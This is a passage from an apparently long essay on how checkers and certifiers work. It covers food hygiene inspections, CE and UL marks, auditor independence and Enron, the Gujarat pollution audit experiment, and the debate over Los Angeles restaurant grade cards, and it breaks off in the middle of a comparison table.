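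### Inspecting a kitchen

Hygiene inspectors work through a checklist on one day, and researchers have measured their disagreements much more thoroughly than those of auditors. In *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease*, Jones, Pavlin and colleagues (2004) analysed 167,574 Tennessee inspections, each scored out of 100 on a 44-item form. Among the 190 inspectors who had done at least 100 inspections, average scores ranged from 69 to 92. Some inspectors may have covered areas with cleaner restaurants, but county averages ranged only from 75 to 88, and the researchers doubted that regional differences in quality explained much of the gap.

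New York assigned its inspectors at random, so that explanation is much less plausible there. Ho's *Does peer review work?* cites a 2009 audit of the city's health department, which found that some inspectors gave an average of 15 violation points and others as many as 50, at a time when 28 meant failure. A restaurant's result could therefore depend on which inspector it was assigned.

Ho and the food safety staff of Seattle and the surrounding county ran the most direct test, a randomised trial. For 16 weeks, half of the inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants in pairs, and each partner scored the kitchen independently. Partners disagreed nearly 60% of the time about identical conditions. Two of them watched the same kitchen make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and could not agree on whether it was a violation. Part of the trouble was knowing the rules, because the model food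 code runs to almost 800 pages. Weekly training sessions then used these disagreements as material. Inspectors in this group later recorded 17% to 19% more violations, mostly because the lenient ones became stricter, and their scores moved closer together. A certifier can therefore improve agreement between inspectors through training, without rewriting the standard.

British inspectors also rate the same kitchen differently. For *Consistency and cognitive influences on the expert judgement of Environmental Health Officers*, Nieboer, Reader and Leardini (2015) sent 35 experienced officers into two staged kitchens at the London School of Economics to rate each on the national scale, from 0 (urgent improvement necessary) to 5 (very good). The kitchen that served pies averaged 4.4, but individual ratings ran from 1 to 5. The sandwich kitchen averaged 2.4, with ratings from 0 to 4. The researchers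 had told half the officers that the pie kitchen had last scored a 2 and the other half that it had scored a 5, but this made no detectable difference. At least in the sandwich kitchen, most of the disagreement came from "confidence in management", or how far the officer trusted the people in charge to keep standards up.

The scoring rules can turn a disagreement about management into a very different rating. Officers give penalty points for hygiene, structure and confidence in management. A business with 5 points under each heading gets the top rating. Suppose another officer agrees about hygiene and structure but gives 20 points for management. The total is 30, which would normally earn a 3, but a separate rule caps the rating when any single score is high, so the business gets a 1. In the pie kitchen, officers' management scores did range from 5 to 20.

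The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because officers had only 30 minutes, could not speak to the chef's manager, and had no copy of the official guidance. Their ratings were still of some use. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, and a different randomly chosen officer rated each kitchen, the pie kitchen would get the higher rating about nine times in ten. A diner can reasonably prefer a 5 to a 2, but has much less reason to prefer a 5 to a 4.

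Paper exercises also suggest that councils rate inconsistently. The Food Standards Agency, which runs the rating scheme in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, once asked councils to rate an imaginary business that deserved a 5. According to The Grocer, nearly one council in ten gave it 3 or less, 16 of the 350 gave it a 1, and one gave it a 0. The agency replied that officers working from documents cannot question anyone, which is true, but they all had the same documents. Most councils gave the expected answer, as did most of the 319 councils in a later exercise described in the British Frozen Food Federation's *FSA publish initial findings of FHRS consistency exercise*. Real ratings also differ from place to place. The Food Standards Agency's *Consistency in regulatory work* summarises research in which English councils differed considerably in their management scores, even after analysts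 allowed for the type of business, its risks and its other scores.

Studies conflict on whether the scores predict illness. Jones and colleagues looked at 49 Tennessee restaurants that had caused outbreaks. These restaurants had averaged 81.2 at their last routine inspection, against 82.2 for all inspections, a difference that could be due to chance. This is probably because the form included so many items besides the critical ones. None of the 12 most common violations was among the 13 items that the state classed as critical to food safety. Inspectors mostly recorded dirty floors, walls and equipment that never touched food. They found at least one critical violation in 44% of the inspections that scored above 80, and in 9,127 inspections that scored above 90.

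*As clean as they look?* (Fleetwood, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) describes a study from Seattle in 1986–87 that found the opposite. Restaurants with poor scores were five times as likely to have an outbreak, and those that broke food temperature rules were ten times as likely. The germs involved may explain some of the difference. The Seattle outbreaks seem to have come mainly from food that restaurants had heated, cooled or stored badly, which an inspector with a thermometer can catch. Norovirus, which caused many outbreaks in Tennessee, depends less on what inspectors check.

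Outbreaks that investigators can trace to a kitchen are also rare. Fleetwood and colleagues studied outbreaks, but they also compared hygiene scores with laboratory tests of food samples, which officers collect in large numbers. The samples did not count towards the rating, and the researchers used ratings that came before the sample results. Businesses that complied better with hygiene law had less contaminated food. Several of the researchers worked for the Food Standards Agency, which has an interest in that result. An older British study, *Comparative study of food retail premises by means of visual inspection* (1995), found no consistent relationship between scores and bacteria, and suggested giving more weight to food temperature. Overall, the British evidence gives some support to the view that the scheme picks out riskier kitchens on average, although two officers may well rate the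 same kitchen differently.

### Products, systems and organisations

Buyers can also misjudge what a certificate covers. A product certificate covers a particular design, such as one model of kettle. A management-system certificate covers how a firm runs itself: whether it has written procedures, follows them, and records and corrects faults. The best-known standard of this kind is ISO 9001, for quality management. An organisation's certificate, such as a charity watchdog's seal, covers the whole body and usually combines many judgements, so a strong record in one area can hide a failure in another. Brundage and colleagues warn against the reverse mistake in AI, judging a whole company by a test of one component.

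Process certificates make sense where bad products are rare and hard to spot. A factory that ships one contaminated pie in a thousand will pass almost any affordable test of finished pies, for the same reason that an auditor misses rare false invoices. Checking whether staff cook every batch hot enough may protect customers better. But a firm can follow its procedures and still make a poor product, because ISO 9001 lets the firm set much of its own specification. Certifiers' rules forbid firms to print a management-system mark on their products or packaging, since shoppers would think someone had tested the product.

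Surgeons and patients made a similar mistake with breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse. The implants carried the CE mark, which European law requires, so patients had good reason to assume that someone had checked what was inside them. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's design file and quality system, but it did not test the implants themselves, and it announced its visits in advance. The company filled most of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared, and hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

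### The UL mark and the CE mark

Most products with a CE mark have had even less outside scrutiny than those implants. For an ordinary kettle, European law lets the maker test the product itself or pay somebody else to, then sign a declaration that it meets the rules and print the mark. An outside body must take part only for riskier products, such as many medical devices, and its four-digit number then usually appears beside the letters. A UL mark on a similar kettle in an American shop means an outside laboratory tested the design.

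| | UL mark on a kettle | CE mark on a kettle |
|---|---|---|
| **Does national or EU law require it?** | No general federal requirement | Yes, for sale in the European Union |
| **Who decides that the kettle passes?** | UL | The maker |
| **Who checks the factory afterwards?** | UL's inspectors | The maker |
| **Who can act if the mark is false?** | UL, by withdrawing it or suing, and public authorities | National authorities, who can order the kettle off the market |

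This doesn't make CE-marked kettles dangerous. A manufacturer that signs a false declaration breaks the law, and importers have duties too. But the protection depends on how often authorities check the goods on sale, which a shopper can't tell from the mark. The mark also can't help her choose between kettles, because every lawful kettle in a European shop carries it.

Both marks are a few letters on a label, with no explanation of who did the testing. The European Commission tells consumers that the CE mark does not mean that an authority approved the product as safe, or that the product was made in Europe, but a shopper who has not read that advice could easily believe either. To tell a self-declared CE mark from one with outside involvement, a shopper would have to know to look for the four-digit number.

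### What the public expects of auditors

Accountants have worried for decades about an expectation gap, the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor undertakes to do. *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), from the international accountancy body ACCA, surveyed 11,000 people in 11 countries after the British contractor Carillion collapsed. City A.M.'s *With increased scrutiny of the profession, it’s time for auditing to be in the public interest* reports that 55% thought auditors were responsible for avoiding company failures, 34% expected them always to detect and report any fraud, and 70% thought audits should evolve to prevent failures. Fewer than half of respondents in any country could say what an auditor does. The share was highest in Greece, at 48%, and only 25% in Britain, according to Scottish Financial News' *More than half of public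 worldwide believe auditors ‘could prevent company failures’*.

Some of the wording encouraged people to agree. City A.M.'s *The public still doesn’t understand audit* reports that in another ACCA survey, of 1,000 people, 48% accepted that "if auditors did their job as they should, we wouldn't have company failures". Many people would agree with that without having thought about audits before. But so many people in so many countries gave similar answers that loaded questions are unlikely to fully explain the results.

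ACCA divides the gap into three parts. The knowledge gap is the public's misunderstanding of what auditors do. The performance gap is auditors' failure to do what their own standards require. The evolution gap is the extra work that the public wants but the standards do not yet require. The division is useful because it does not blame the whole gap on public ignorance, as an accountants' body might be tempted to do. The public is partly right, since auditors do undertake to look for fraud that is large enough to be material. The one-third who expect auditors always to catch any fraud are right about the task but ignore materiality and reasonable assurance.

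### Longer audit reports

Regulators tried to narrow the gap by having auditors explain their work. The traditional audit report was about a page of standard wording. For financial years starting from October 2012, auditors of large listed British companies had to describe the main risks of misstatement they had dealt with and how they had applied materiality. From 2016, international standards required auditors to report "key audit matters", the areas that needed most of their attention, such as the value of a business the company had bought. American auditors began to report "critical audit matters" in 2019.

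Investors seem to have learned little from the longer reports. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom*, found no significant change in how investors reacted to the reports, in audit quality or in audit fees. In *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?*, Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson later found one reason, which was that investors already knew about most of the risks from the company's own announcements and earlier reports.

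Another British study, *Impact of Auditor Report Changes on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Costs* (Reid, Carcello and colleagues, 2019), found better accounts after the change, with fewer signs that managers were manipulating profits, and no significant rise in audit costs. Having to describe a risk in public could plausibly make auditors examine it more carefully and managers more cautious, even if investors learn nothing new. But Gutierrez and colleagues found no evidence of better audits. The two studies used different measures and comparison companies, and both had to infer quality from patterns in the accounts, so it remains unclear whether the change improved quality.

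Neither study tested whether the public understood audits any better. When ACCA ran its survey about six years after the British reform, three quarters of British respondents still could not describe an audit, and ACCA wrote that the gap had not closed. Making audit reports longer will lead few new people to read them.

### Could any affordable audit exclude fraud?

Auditors reply that nobody could supply what the public wants at a reasonable price. They are clearly right about small frauds. If one invoice in a thousand is false, an auditor has to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a false one, and a typical small British company pays about £5,000 for its whole audit. Even checking every invoice would not be enough if a supplier helped with the fraud, because the paperwork would look genuine. Such an audit would often cost shareholders more than the fraud itself.

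The reply is much weaker when a fraud makes up a large part of the accounts. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that year that its auditor, EY, had for three years failed to ask a Singapore bank directly about accounts supposed to hold up to €1 billion, relying instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. EY's failure to detect the missing cash belongs in the performance gap, and the cost of a perfect audit does not excuse it, because a letter to a bank is one of the cheapest checks an auditor can make.

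Auditors could also say more precisely what their fee buys. British reports now print the materiality figure, so a shareholder can see that the auditor was not looking for errors below, say, £500,000. But the reports do not estimate the chance that the auditor would have found a £5 million fraud, and "reasonable assurance" is not defined as a numerical probability.

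## Independence of the checker from the firm that pays

In 1981, the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting and report it. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) discusses this definition. Discovering a breach mainly takes competence, while reporting it takes independence. A skilled auditor who finds 90% of breaches but reports only half of them exposes 45%, so a less skilled auditor who finds 60% and reports them all exposes more.

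A checker's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, who can dismiss it, and whether it sells the firm anything else. In the auditee-pays model, the firm selects and pays its checker and can usually replace it. The power to choose and dismiss the checker probably matters more than payment, although payment gets most of the attention. British learner drivers, for example, pay for their own driving tests, but a government agency supplies the examiner, who earns no more for passing a bad driver. Selling other services can make a checker too lenient or too strict. An accounting firm that hopes to sell advice may avoid upsetting a client's managers, while a garage that tests and repairs cars may fail a sound car to sell repairs.

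Accountants also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor who owns $100 of a client's shares has almost no reason to lie, but professional rules forbid the holding because outsiders cannot easily tell a small holding from a large one. Another auditor may own no shares and follow every rule, yet work in an office that would close if one client left. Whether an auditor appears independent affects whether people rely on the audit opinion, but they are right to rely on it only if the auditor would report bad news.

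### When honesty pays

Suppose a client pays its checker $1 million a year and will leave if it fails the check. If the checker otherwise expects to keep the client indefinitely, and discounts future income at 10% a year, the client is worth $1 million / 0.10, or $10 million. A false pass has a 5% chance of exposure. Write *V* for the value of keeping the client, *p* for the chance of exposure and *L* for what exposure would cost. A checker that cares only about money stays honest if

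p × L > V

Here, 5% of the checker's loss from exposure must exceed $10 million, so the loss must be more than $200 million, or 200 times the annual fee.

| Situation | Value of keeping the client | Chance of exposure | Loss needed to keep the checker honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $10 million | 5% | $200 million |
| The client also buys $1 million of advice a year | $20 million | 5% | $400 million |
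| Only $200,000 of the $1 million fee is profit | $2 million | 5% | $40 million |
| The checker must give up the client after three more years | $2.5 million | 5% | $50 million |
| Repeat checks raise the chance of exposure | $10 million | 20% | $50 million |

Dishonesty is harder to deter when exposure comes late. At the same discount rate, a ten-year delay would raise the required loss from $200 million to about $520 million. Small checkers are also hard to deter, because a checker worth $50 million cannot lose $200 million. At these odds, even bankruptcy would be too small a penalty, so deterrence would require making exposure more likely, making the client less valuable to the checker, or punishing the individuals involved.

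### What a large auditor has to lose

DeAngelo argued that large auditors have enough to lose to keep them independent. An auditor's first year with a client costs more than later years because the auditor has to learn the client's business. Auditors competing for the client therefore bid less than the first year will cost them, a practice called low-balling, and recover the money by charging more than their costs later. They lose those later profits if the client leaves, which gives the client power over them. But an auditor with many clients earns such profits from all of them, and could lose all of those profits if it were caught helping one client cheat. DeAngelo compared these profits to a collateral bond, which the auditor forfeits if it misbehaves.

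With 1,000 clients like the one in the example, an auditor has $10 billion at stake. It should refuse to cheat for one of them if exposure would drive away more than 2% of the rest. An auditor with ten such clients has only $100 million at stake and would gain by cheating even if exposure drove all of them away. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, builds a general theory on this reasoning, in which the key private incentive for good audits is spreading fee income across clients. Even before 1934, American companies tended to favour auditors whose fees came from many clients.

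Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much after the first year, and that it was unclear why having more to lose would make an auditor better at discovering a breach. The early tests they reviewed were inconclusive. When 51 American companies switched between the eight largest auditors and smaller ones in the 1970s, share prices moved in the expected directions, but not by a statistically significant amount. The largest auditors charged no more than others in a sample of 397 American audits, but did charge more in a sample of 136 Australian companies. Share prices and audit fees also reflect what investors and clients believed about large auditors, and those beliefs could have been wrong.

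High fees are also hard to interpret, because they may pay for extra work, compensate the auditor for taking on a risky client or reward leniency. Moon (2018), in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For*, calls the evidence mixed. One study found that companies paying unusually high fees later had to correct their accounts less often, and another found the opposite.

Credit rating agencies provide a better test of whether reputation is enough, since they are large and have many clients. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, which is hard to explain if fear for its reputation kept it impartial. The paper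 also cites a study of one agency's ratings of complex debt products, which found that the internal team monitoring the ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded ratings team.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with revenue of about $9.3 billion in 2001. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron used partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts, and Andersen gave those accounts clean opinions. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for earlier years by almost $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

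DeAngelo's reasoning implies that Andersen should have refused to pass Enron's accounts. Enron supplied about 0.6% of Andersen's revenue. If Enron was about as profitable as other clients and a false pass had a 5% chance of exposure, refusing was more profitable as long as exposure would cost Andersen more than 11% of its business. Andersen ended up losing nearly all of its business.

One explanation is that the partners who made the decisions had different incentives from the firm as a whole. A firm can have thousands of clients while one of its offices or partners depends on a single client. David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, had built much of his career on that one client. If Enron left, much of the loss would fall on him, whereas a scandal would hurt partners around the world.

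Andersen also had some reason to think that being exposed for a bad audit would do it little harm. Waste Management, another client, admitted in 1998 that it had overstated past profits by about $1.7 billion before tax. Andersen paid a $7 million penalty over those audits in 2001 and kept most of its other clients.

Andersen's leaders saw the risk. In February 2001, senior partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. A note of the meeting recorded that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an internal accounting expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. In March 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen took him off Enron's questions, so Enron got a critic removed without having to dismiss its auditor.

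The Andersen scandal is strong evidence that size alone does not keep an auditor honest. It cannot show that large auditors are less honest than small ones, because Andersen audited thousands of other companies and small auditors may do worse without attracting news coverage. The reputation argument also requires a way to make each partner care about the whole firm's losses, such as a review by colleagues who earn nothing from the client and whom the client cannot remove.

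### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Many critics blamed Andersen's consulting, which brought in more than half of its Enron fees. In the worked example, dropping the consulting would have cut the loss needed to keep Andersen honest from about 11% of its business to about 5%. But Andersen would still have had a $25 million audit fee to protect.

The wider evidence against consulting is weaker than the Enron story suggests. In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied American companies that had to correct their accounts. They found no significant evidence that companies made more corrections if they had paid their auditor to design financial computer systems or do internal audit work. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor made fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned something useful from the work.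 Some other, unspecified services were associated with more corrections. Because companies choose which services to buy, none of these comparisons proves that the services caused the difference.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, before this evidence was available. It bans auditors from selling bookkeeping, financial systems design, internal auditing and several other services to listed companies they audit. A committee of independent directors must choose, pay and oversee the auditor and approve any other services it may still sell. The partner in charge must hand the audit to another partner after five years. An audit firm must also give up a client whose new finance chief worked on the client's audit for the firm within the past year. The Act also put auditors of listed companies under public supervision.

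The committee rule probably addresses the conflict most directly, because it takes the decision away from the managers whose figures the auditor checks. But the company still pays the auditor, and directors may also dislike bad news. Even shareholders can gain from inflated accounts if they sell in time. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of forcing companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Writing in 2013, they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

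### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues then tested such a reform. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the plant's pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

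But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and the prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time). Plants that reported a price paid 24,000 on average, and both auditors and plants told the researchers that plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly chose 233 of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, for a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. For 2009 and 2010, they assigned an auditor at random to each plant in the new system and paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and usually leave a small profit. Engineering colleges, which could not compete for these audits, made unannounced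 visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "back-checks" typically came ten days after the audit.

In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Late that year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system, without warning their auditors.

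Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found that 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the colleges found, which suggests that many were writing down a safe-looking number without measuring anything.

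Across eight air and water pollutants, 56% of back-check readings in the old system were within the limits. Auditors reported about 85% of readings within the limits, so roughly 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this false-compliance rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but some cheating continued. Its auditors still reported 39% of soot readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

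The result cannot be due to more honest auditors volunteering for the new system, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported compliance less often at plants in the new one. Incentives made a difference even though some psychologists had suggested that auditors in general are too closely tied to their clients for incentives to matter. Those ties may be harder to break in a financial audit, where the same people can work with a client for years.

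About six months after the last audits, pollution readings were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The rise was small because nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. A few very dirty plants in the old system also affect the average, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11.

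The pattern fits the way the regulator punished plants. It ordered power cuts or threatened closure in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave the worst polluters a good reason to clean up. If the regulator had ignored the reports, better auditing might have made them more accurate without reducing pollution much.

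The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because the researchers introduced all three together. Bonuses for accuracy began a year later, just as the pollution that auditors reported rose sharply. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not assign them separately, so another change at the same time could explain the rise.

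There are good reasons to think that random assignment, back-checks and adequate fees depend on one another. If nobody repeated the measurements, auditors could take a higher fee and still invent their readings. With back-checks alone, plants could still choose a lenient auditor, so leniency would still bring auditors business. Randomly assigned auditors would skimp on the work if the fee did not cover its cost. The incentive calculation also supports combining the measures, since random assignment reduces what an auditor earns from a false pass and back-checks increase the chance of exposure.

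The result may not transfer easily to other kinds of check. A college can measure the same chimney again ten days later, but an officer's judgement of a restaurant manager or an auditor's view of whether a company will survive is harder to repeat. The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers could eventually collude with auditors. They put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

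### Who pays in food and supply chains

Supermarkets that require food safety certificates usually leave their suppliers to choose and pay the auditor. In *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing*, Lytton and McAllister (2014) report that suppliers want the cheapest certificate their customers will accept, and that some auditors, wanting their business, probe less deeply and play down the risks they find. The market is large and competitive. According to the Canadian food lawyer Ronald Doering, there are more than 500 food safety audit firms, and nine of the leading ones report more than 200,000 audits and inspections a year. He adds that Lytton and McAllister examined several safeguards and concluded that auditors still had too little financial incentive to be rigorous.

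Food in Canada, a trade magazine, reports that Peanut Corporation of America had just received a "Superior" audit rating when investigators linked it to a salmonella outbreak in 2009 that made 691 people ill and killed nine. Such cases cannot show how often paid auditors miss dangers, or whether they miss them because of who pays. Even an honest auditor can miss contamination on a short, announced visit.

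In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) summarise their study of nearly 17,000 audits of factory working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers. The audits checked compliance with codes of conduct. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when members of the team had visited the supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when it was all male.

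Auditors may report fewer violations because suppliers that pay for their own audits have better factories, or because a supplier has fixed its problems since the last visit, rather than because the audit was laxer. These explanations are hard to rule out without back-checks like those in Gujarat. But the training result is hard to explain by better factories alone, and the payment result matches the incentive calculation. Together with the Gujarat experiment, these results are good evidence that having the audited firm pay weakens checks outside finance too.

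Checkers can also be biased when the firm has no power over them. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, by Maria Ibáñez and Michael Toffel, analysed thousands of food safety inspections. Inspectors cited more violations if the previous place they visited had done badly. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports that they also cited 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, and 5.1% fewer when a visit might make them finish late. At 3.2% per inspection, the fifth restaurant of the day would get about 12% fewer citations than the first. This difference is small compared with the gaps between individual inspectors in Tennessee and New York. Changing who pays would not remove it, but better scheduling might.

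### Other ways to choose and pay a checker

Each alternative to the auditee-pays model removes part of the conflict and brings a problem of its own.

| Remedy | Evidence in its favour | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| **Random assignment** | Part of the successful Gujarat package | The checker may not know the firm's business |
| **Fixed fees from a central pool** | Part of the same package | Checkers can take the money and skip the work unless somebody checks them |
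| **Payment by insurers** | The early history of UL, but no experiment | Insurers care mainly about losses they have to cover |
| **Payment by buyers** | More reported violations in supply-chain audits | Buyers may not understand the reports, or may prefer not to pay |
| **Rotation** | Fewer reported violations when a team returns to a supplier | New checkers have to learn the business, and Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports |

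Random assignment works better for simple, repeated measurements than for the audit of a multinational bank, which a new auditor may need a year or more to understand. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Random assignment also stops good checkers from winning clients through their reputation. That matters little where clients want leniency, but it would be a loss where lenders or investors reward firms for choosing a strict auditor.

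The people who use a checker's results could pay for them instead of the firm being checked, but they are hard to charge. Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began charging the companies they rated, partly, many economists think, because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. A supermarket can more easily pay for an audit of its supplier, because it gets much of the benefit. But according to NC State's *Experts*, a university news release about research on food audits, buyers may lack the background to understand the audits they request.

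Rotation reduces what a checker can earn by pleasing any one client. But if the checker is very unlikely to be caught, even that smaller gain can make cheating worthwhile, and a checker known to be lenient can replace each departing client with another. This probably explains why the limit in Gujarat achieved so little under the old system.

A more modest reform is to make firms pay before they know the result. In 2008, New York's attorney general and credit rating agencies agreed to require upfront payment. This stops a company from paying only for the rating it likes, although it can still use a different agency for its next bond.

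Brundage and colleagues list similar options for AI companies, including payment by insurers, regulator-run pools, and an industry-wide levy. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they do not recommend any model yet because there is so little evidence.

A voluntary certification scheme could copy much of the Gujarat system without a new law. It could assign its own inspectors, pay them a fixed fee from pooled subscriptions and have someone repeat a sample of their checks. An individual inspector would gain nothing by pleasing a particular firm. But the scheme would still depend on fees from the firms it certifies, and those firms could leave for an easier scheme. Even in Gujarat, where plants had no legal alternative, about 30% of those in the experiment filed no audit report in a typical year. A voluntary scheme would therefore need either buyers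 who refuse the easier certificate or income that does not depend on how many firms it passes.

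## Publishing the result: the evidence from food hygiene ratings

Inspection results can help diners choose a restaurant only if diners see them. San Diego has graded its restaurants since 1947. A 2003 study credited public grades in Los Angeles with a large fall in food poisoning, and nearly 30 places, from Seattle to South Korea, later adopted public grades. Researchers have since argued about whether the grades contributed to that fall.

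### Switching restaurants or cleaning kitchens

A published grade could prevent illness because diners leave dirty restaurants for clean ones, or because owners clean their kitchens when they expect diners to check the grade. Suppose a fifth of meals come from dirty kitchens, which make 4 diners in 10,000 ill, and the rest come from clean kitchens, which make 1 in 10,000 ill. The overall rate of illness is then 1.6 in 10,000. It falls by about 2% if the dirty kitchens lose 5% of their customers to clean ones, and by about 19% if half of the dirty kitchens clean up. A large drop in illness with only a small shift in sales would therefore suggest that kitchens had become cleaner.

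To separate the two explanations, researchers need each restaurant's sales, which show whether diners switched, and a measure of hygiene that the grades cannot distort. Official inspection scores are a poor measure because inspectors may become more lenient once a low score costs the owner money. Researchers also need illness figures from a similar place without grades, since food poisoning rises and falls for many other reasons.

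### The Los Angeles grade cards

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously for grade cards, and inspectors began issuing them in January 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection results, restaurants' sales and hospital admissions before and after the change.

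Before the grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's sales did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B. The cards raised hygiene scores by about 5%, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. Jin and Leslie concluded that kitchens must have become cleaner, because diners switching to cleaner restaurants could not fully explain such a large fall.

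The study also compared voluntary with compulsory display. Each city in the county could decide whether to make restaurants show their cards. In cities that had not yet done so, inspectors issued the same cards and owners chose whether to put them up. Hygiene improved by nearly as much under voluntary display. But owners may have expected display to become compulsory soon. The share of restaurants in cities with compulsory display rose from less than 5% in early 1998 to 80% by the end of the year.

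### The salmonella outbreak

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) challenged the finding about illness but did not re-examine the findings about sales and scores. Ho and colleagues extended the original hospital data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009 and added decades of illness reports that doctors and laboratories must file by law. The longer records showed that southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history just before the original data began. Contaminated eggs from a single large ranch seem to have been the main cause.

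Salmonella cases were already falling when Los Angeles introduced its restaurant grade cards in 1998. Reported cases there fell from 25.2 per 100,000 people in 1994 to 20.0 in 1997, and then to 16.1 in 1998. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, they fell from 24.8 to 20.3 and then to 12.0, a larger fall in 1998 than in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues then applied the original statistical model to the rest of southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998. The estimated effect of these imaginary cards was about the same as that of the real ones.

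The model also had a technical flaw. The original study compared Los Angeles with other places, and compared foodborne illness with digestive disorders that have nothing to do with food poisoning, such as ulcers. The standard calculation for such a comparison is

effect = (foodborne change in Los Angeles − foodborne change elsewhere) − (other digestive change in Los Angeles − other digestive change elsewhere)

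The changes below are in the logarithm of hospital admissions, where −0.19 means a fall of about 17%.

| | Los Angeles | Rest of southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Foodborne illness** | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| **Other digestive disorders** | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |

The estimated effect is close to zero (0.02 before rounding). The original model, however, assumed that admissions for food poisoning and for other disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. In the rest of southern California one was falling and the other rising, so the model replaced both trends with their average, −0.05. Compared with that average, Los Angeles appeared to have unusually good results for food poisoning and unusually bad ones for other disorders, and the model gave an effect of −0.28, or a fall of about 24%.

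Even the corrected estimates are imprecise. Over 1993–2009, with southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect of compulsory display is a rise of about 3%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 23%. A 20% fall is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

### Which places to compare

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion in their reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen markedly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, for example if a restaurant chain tightened its rules across the region. Those counties would then make a poor comparison.

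In a final response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) agreed that spillovers would undermine the southern comparison, but pointed out that spillovers would also undermine the original study, which relied on differences between neighbouring areas. They noted that Jin and Leslie now accepted that estimates with separate trends for the two kinds of illness were more trustworthy.

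| Comparison for Los Angeles | What it assumes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
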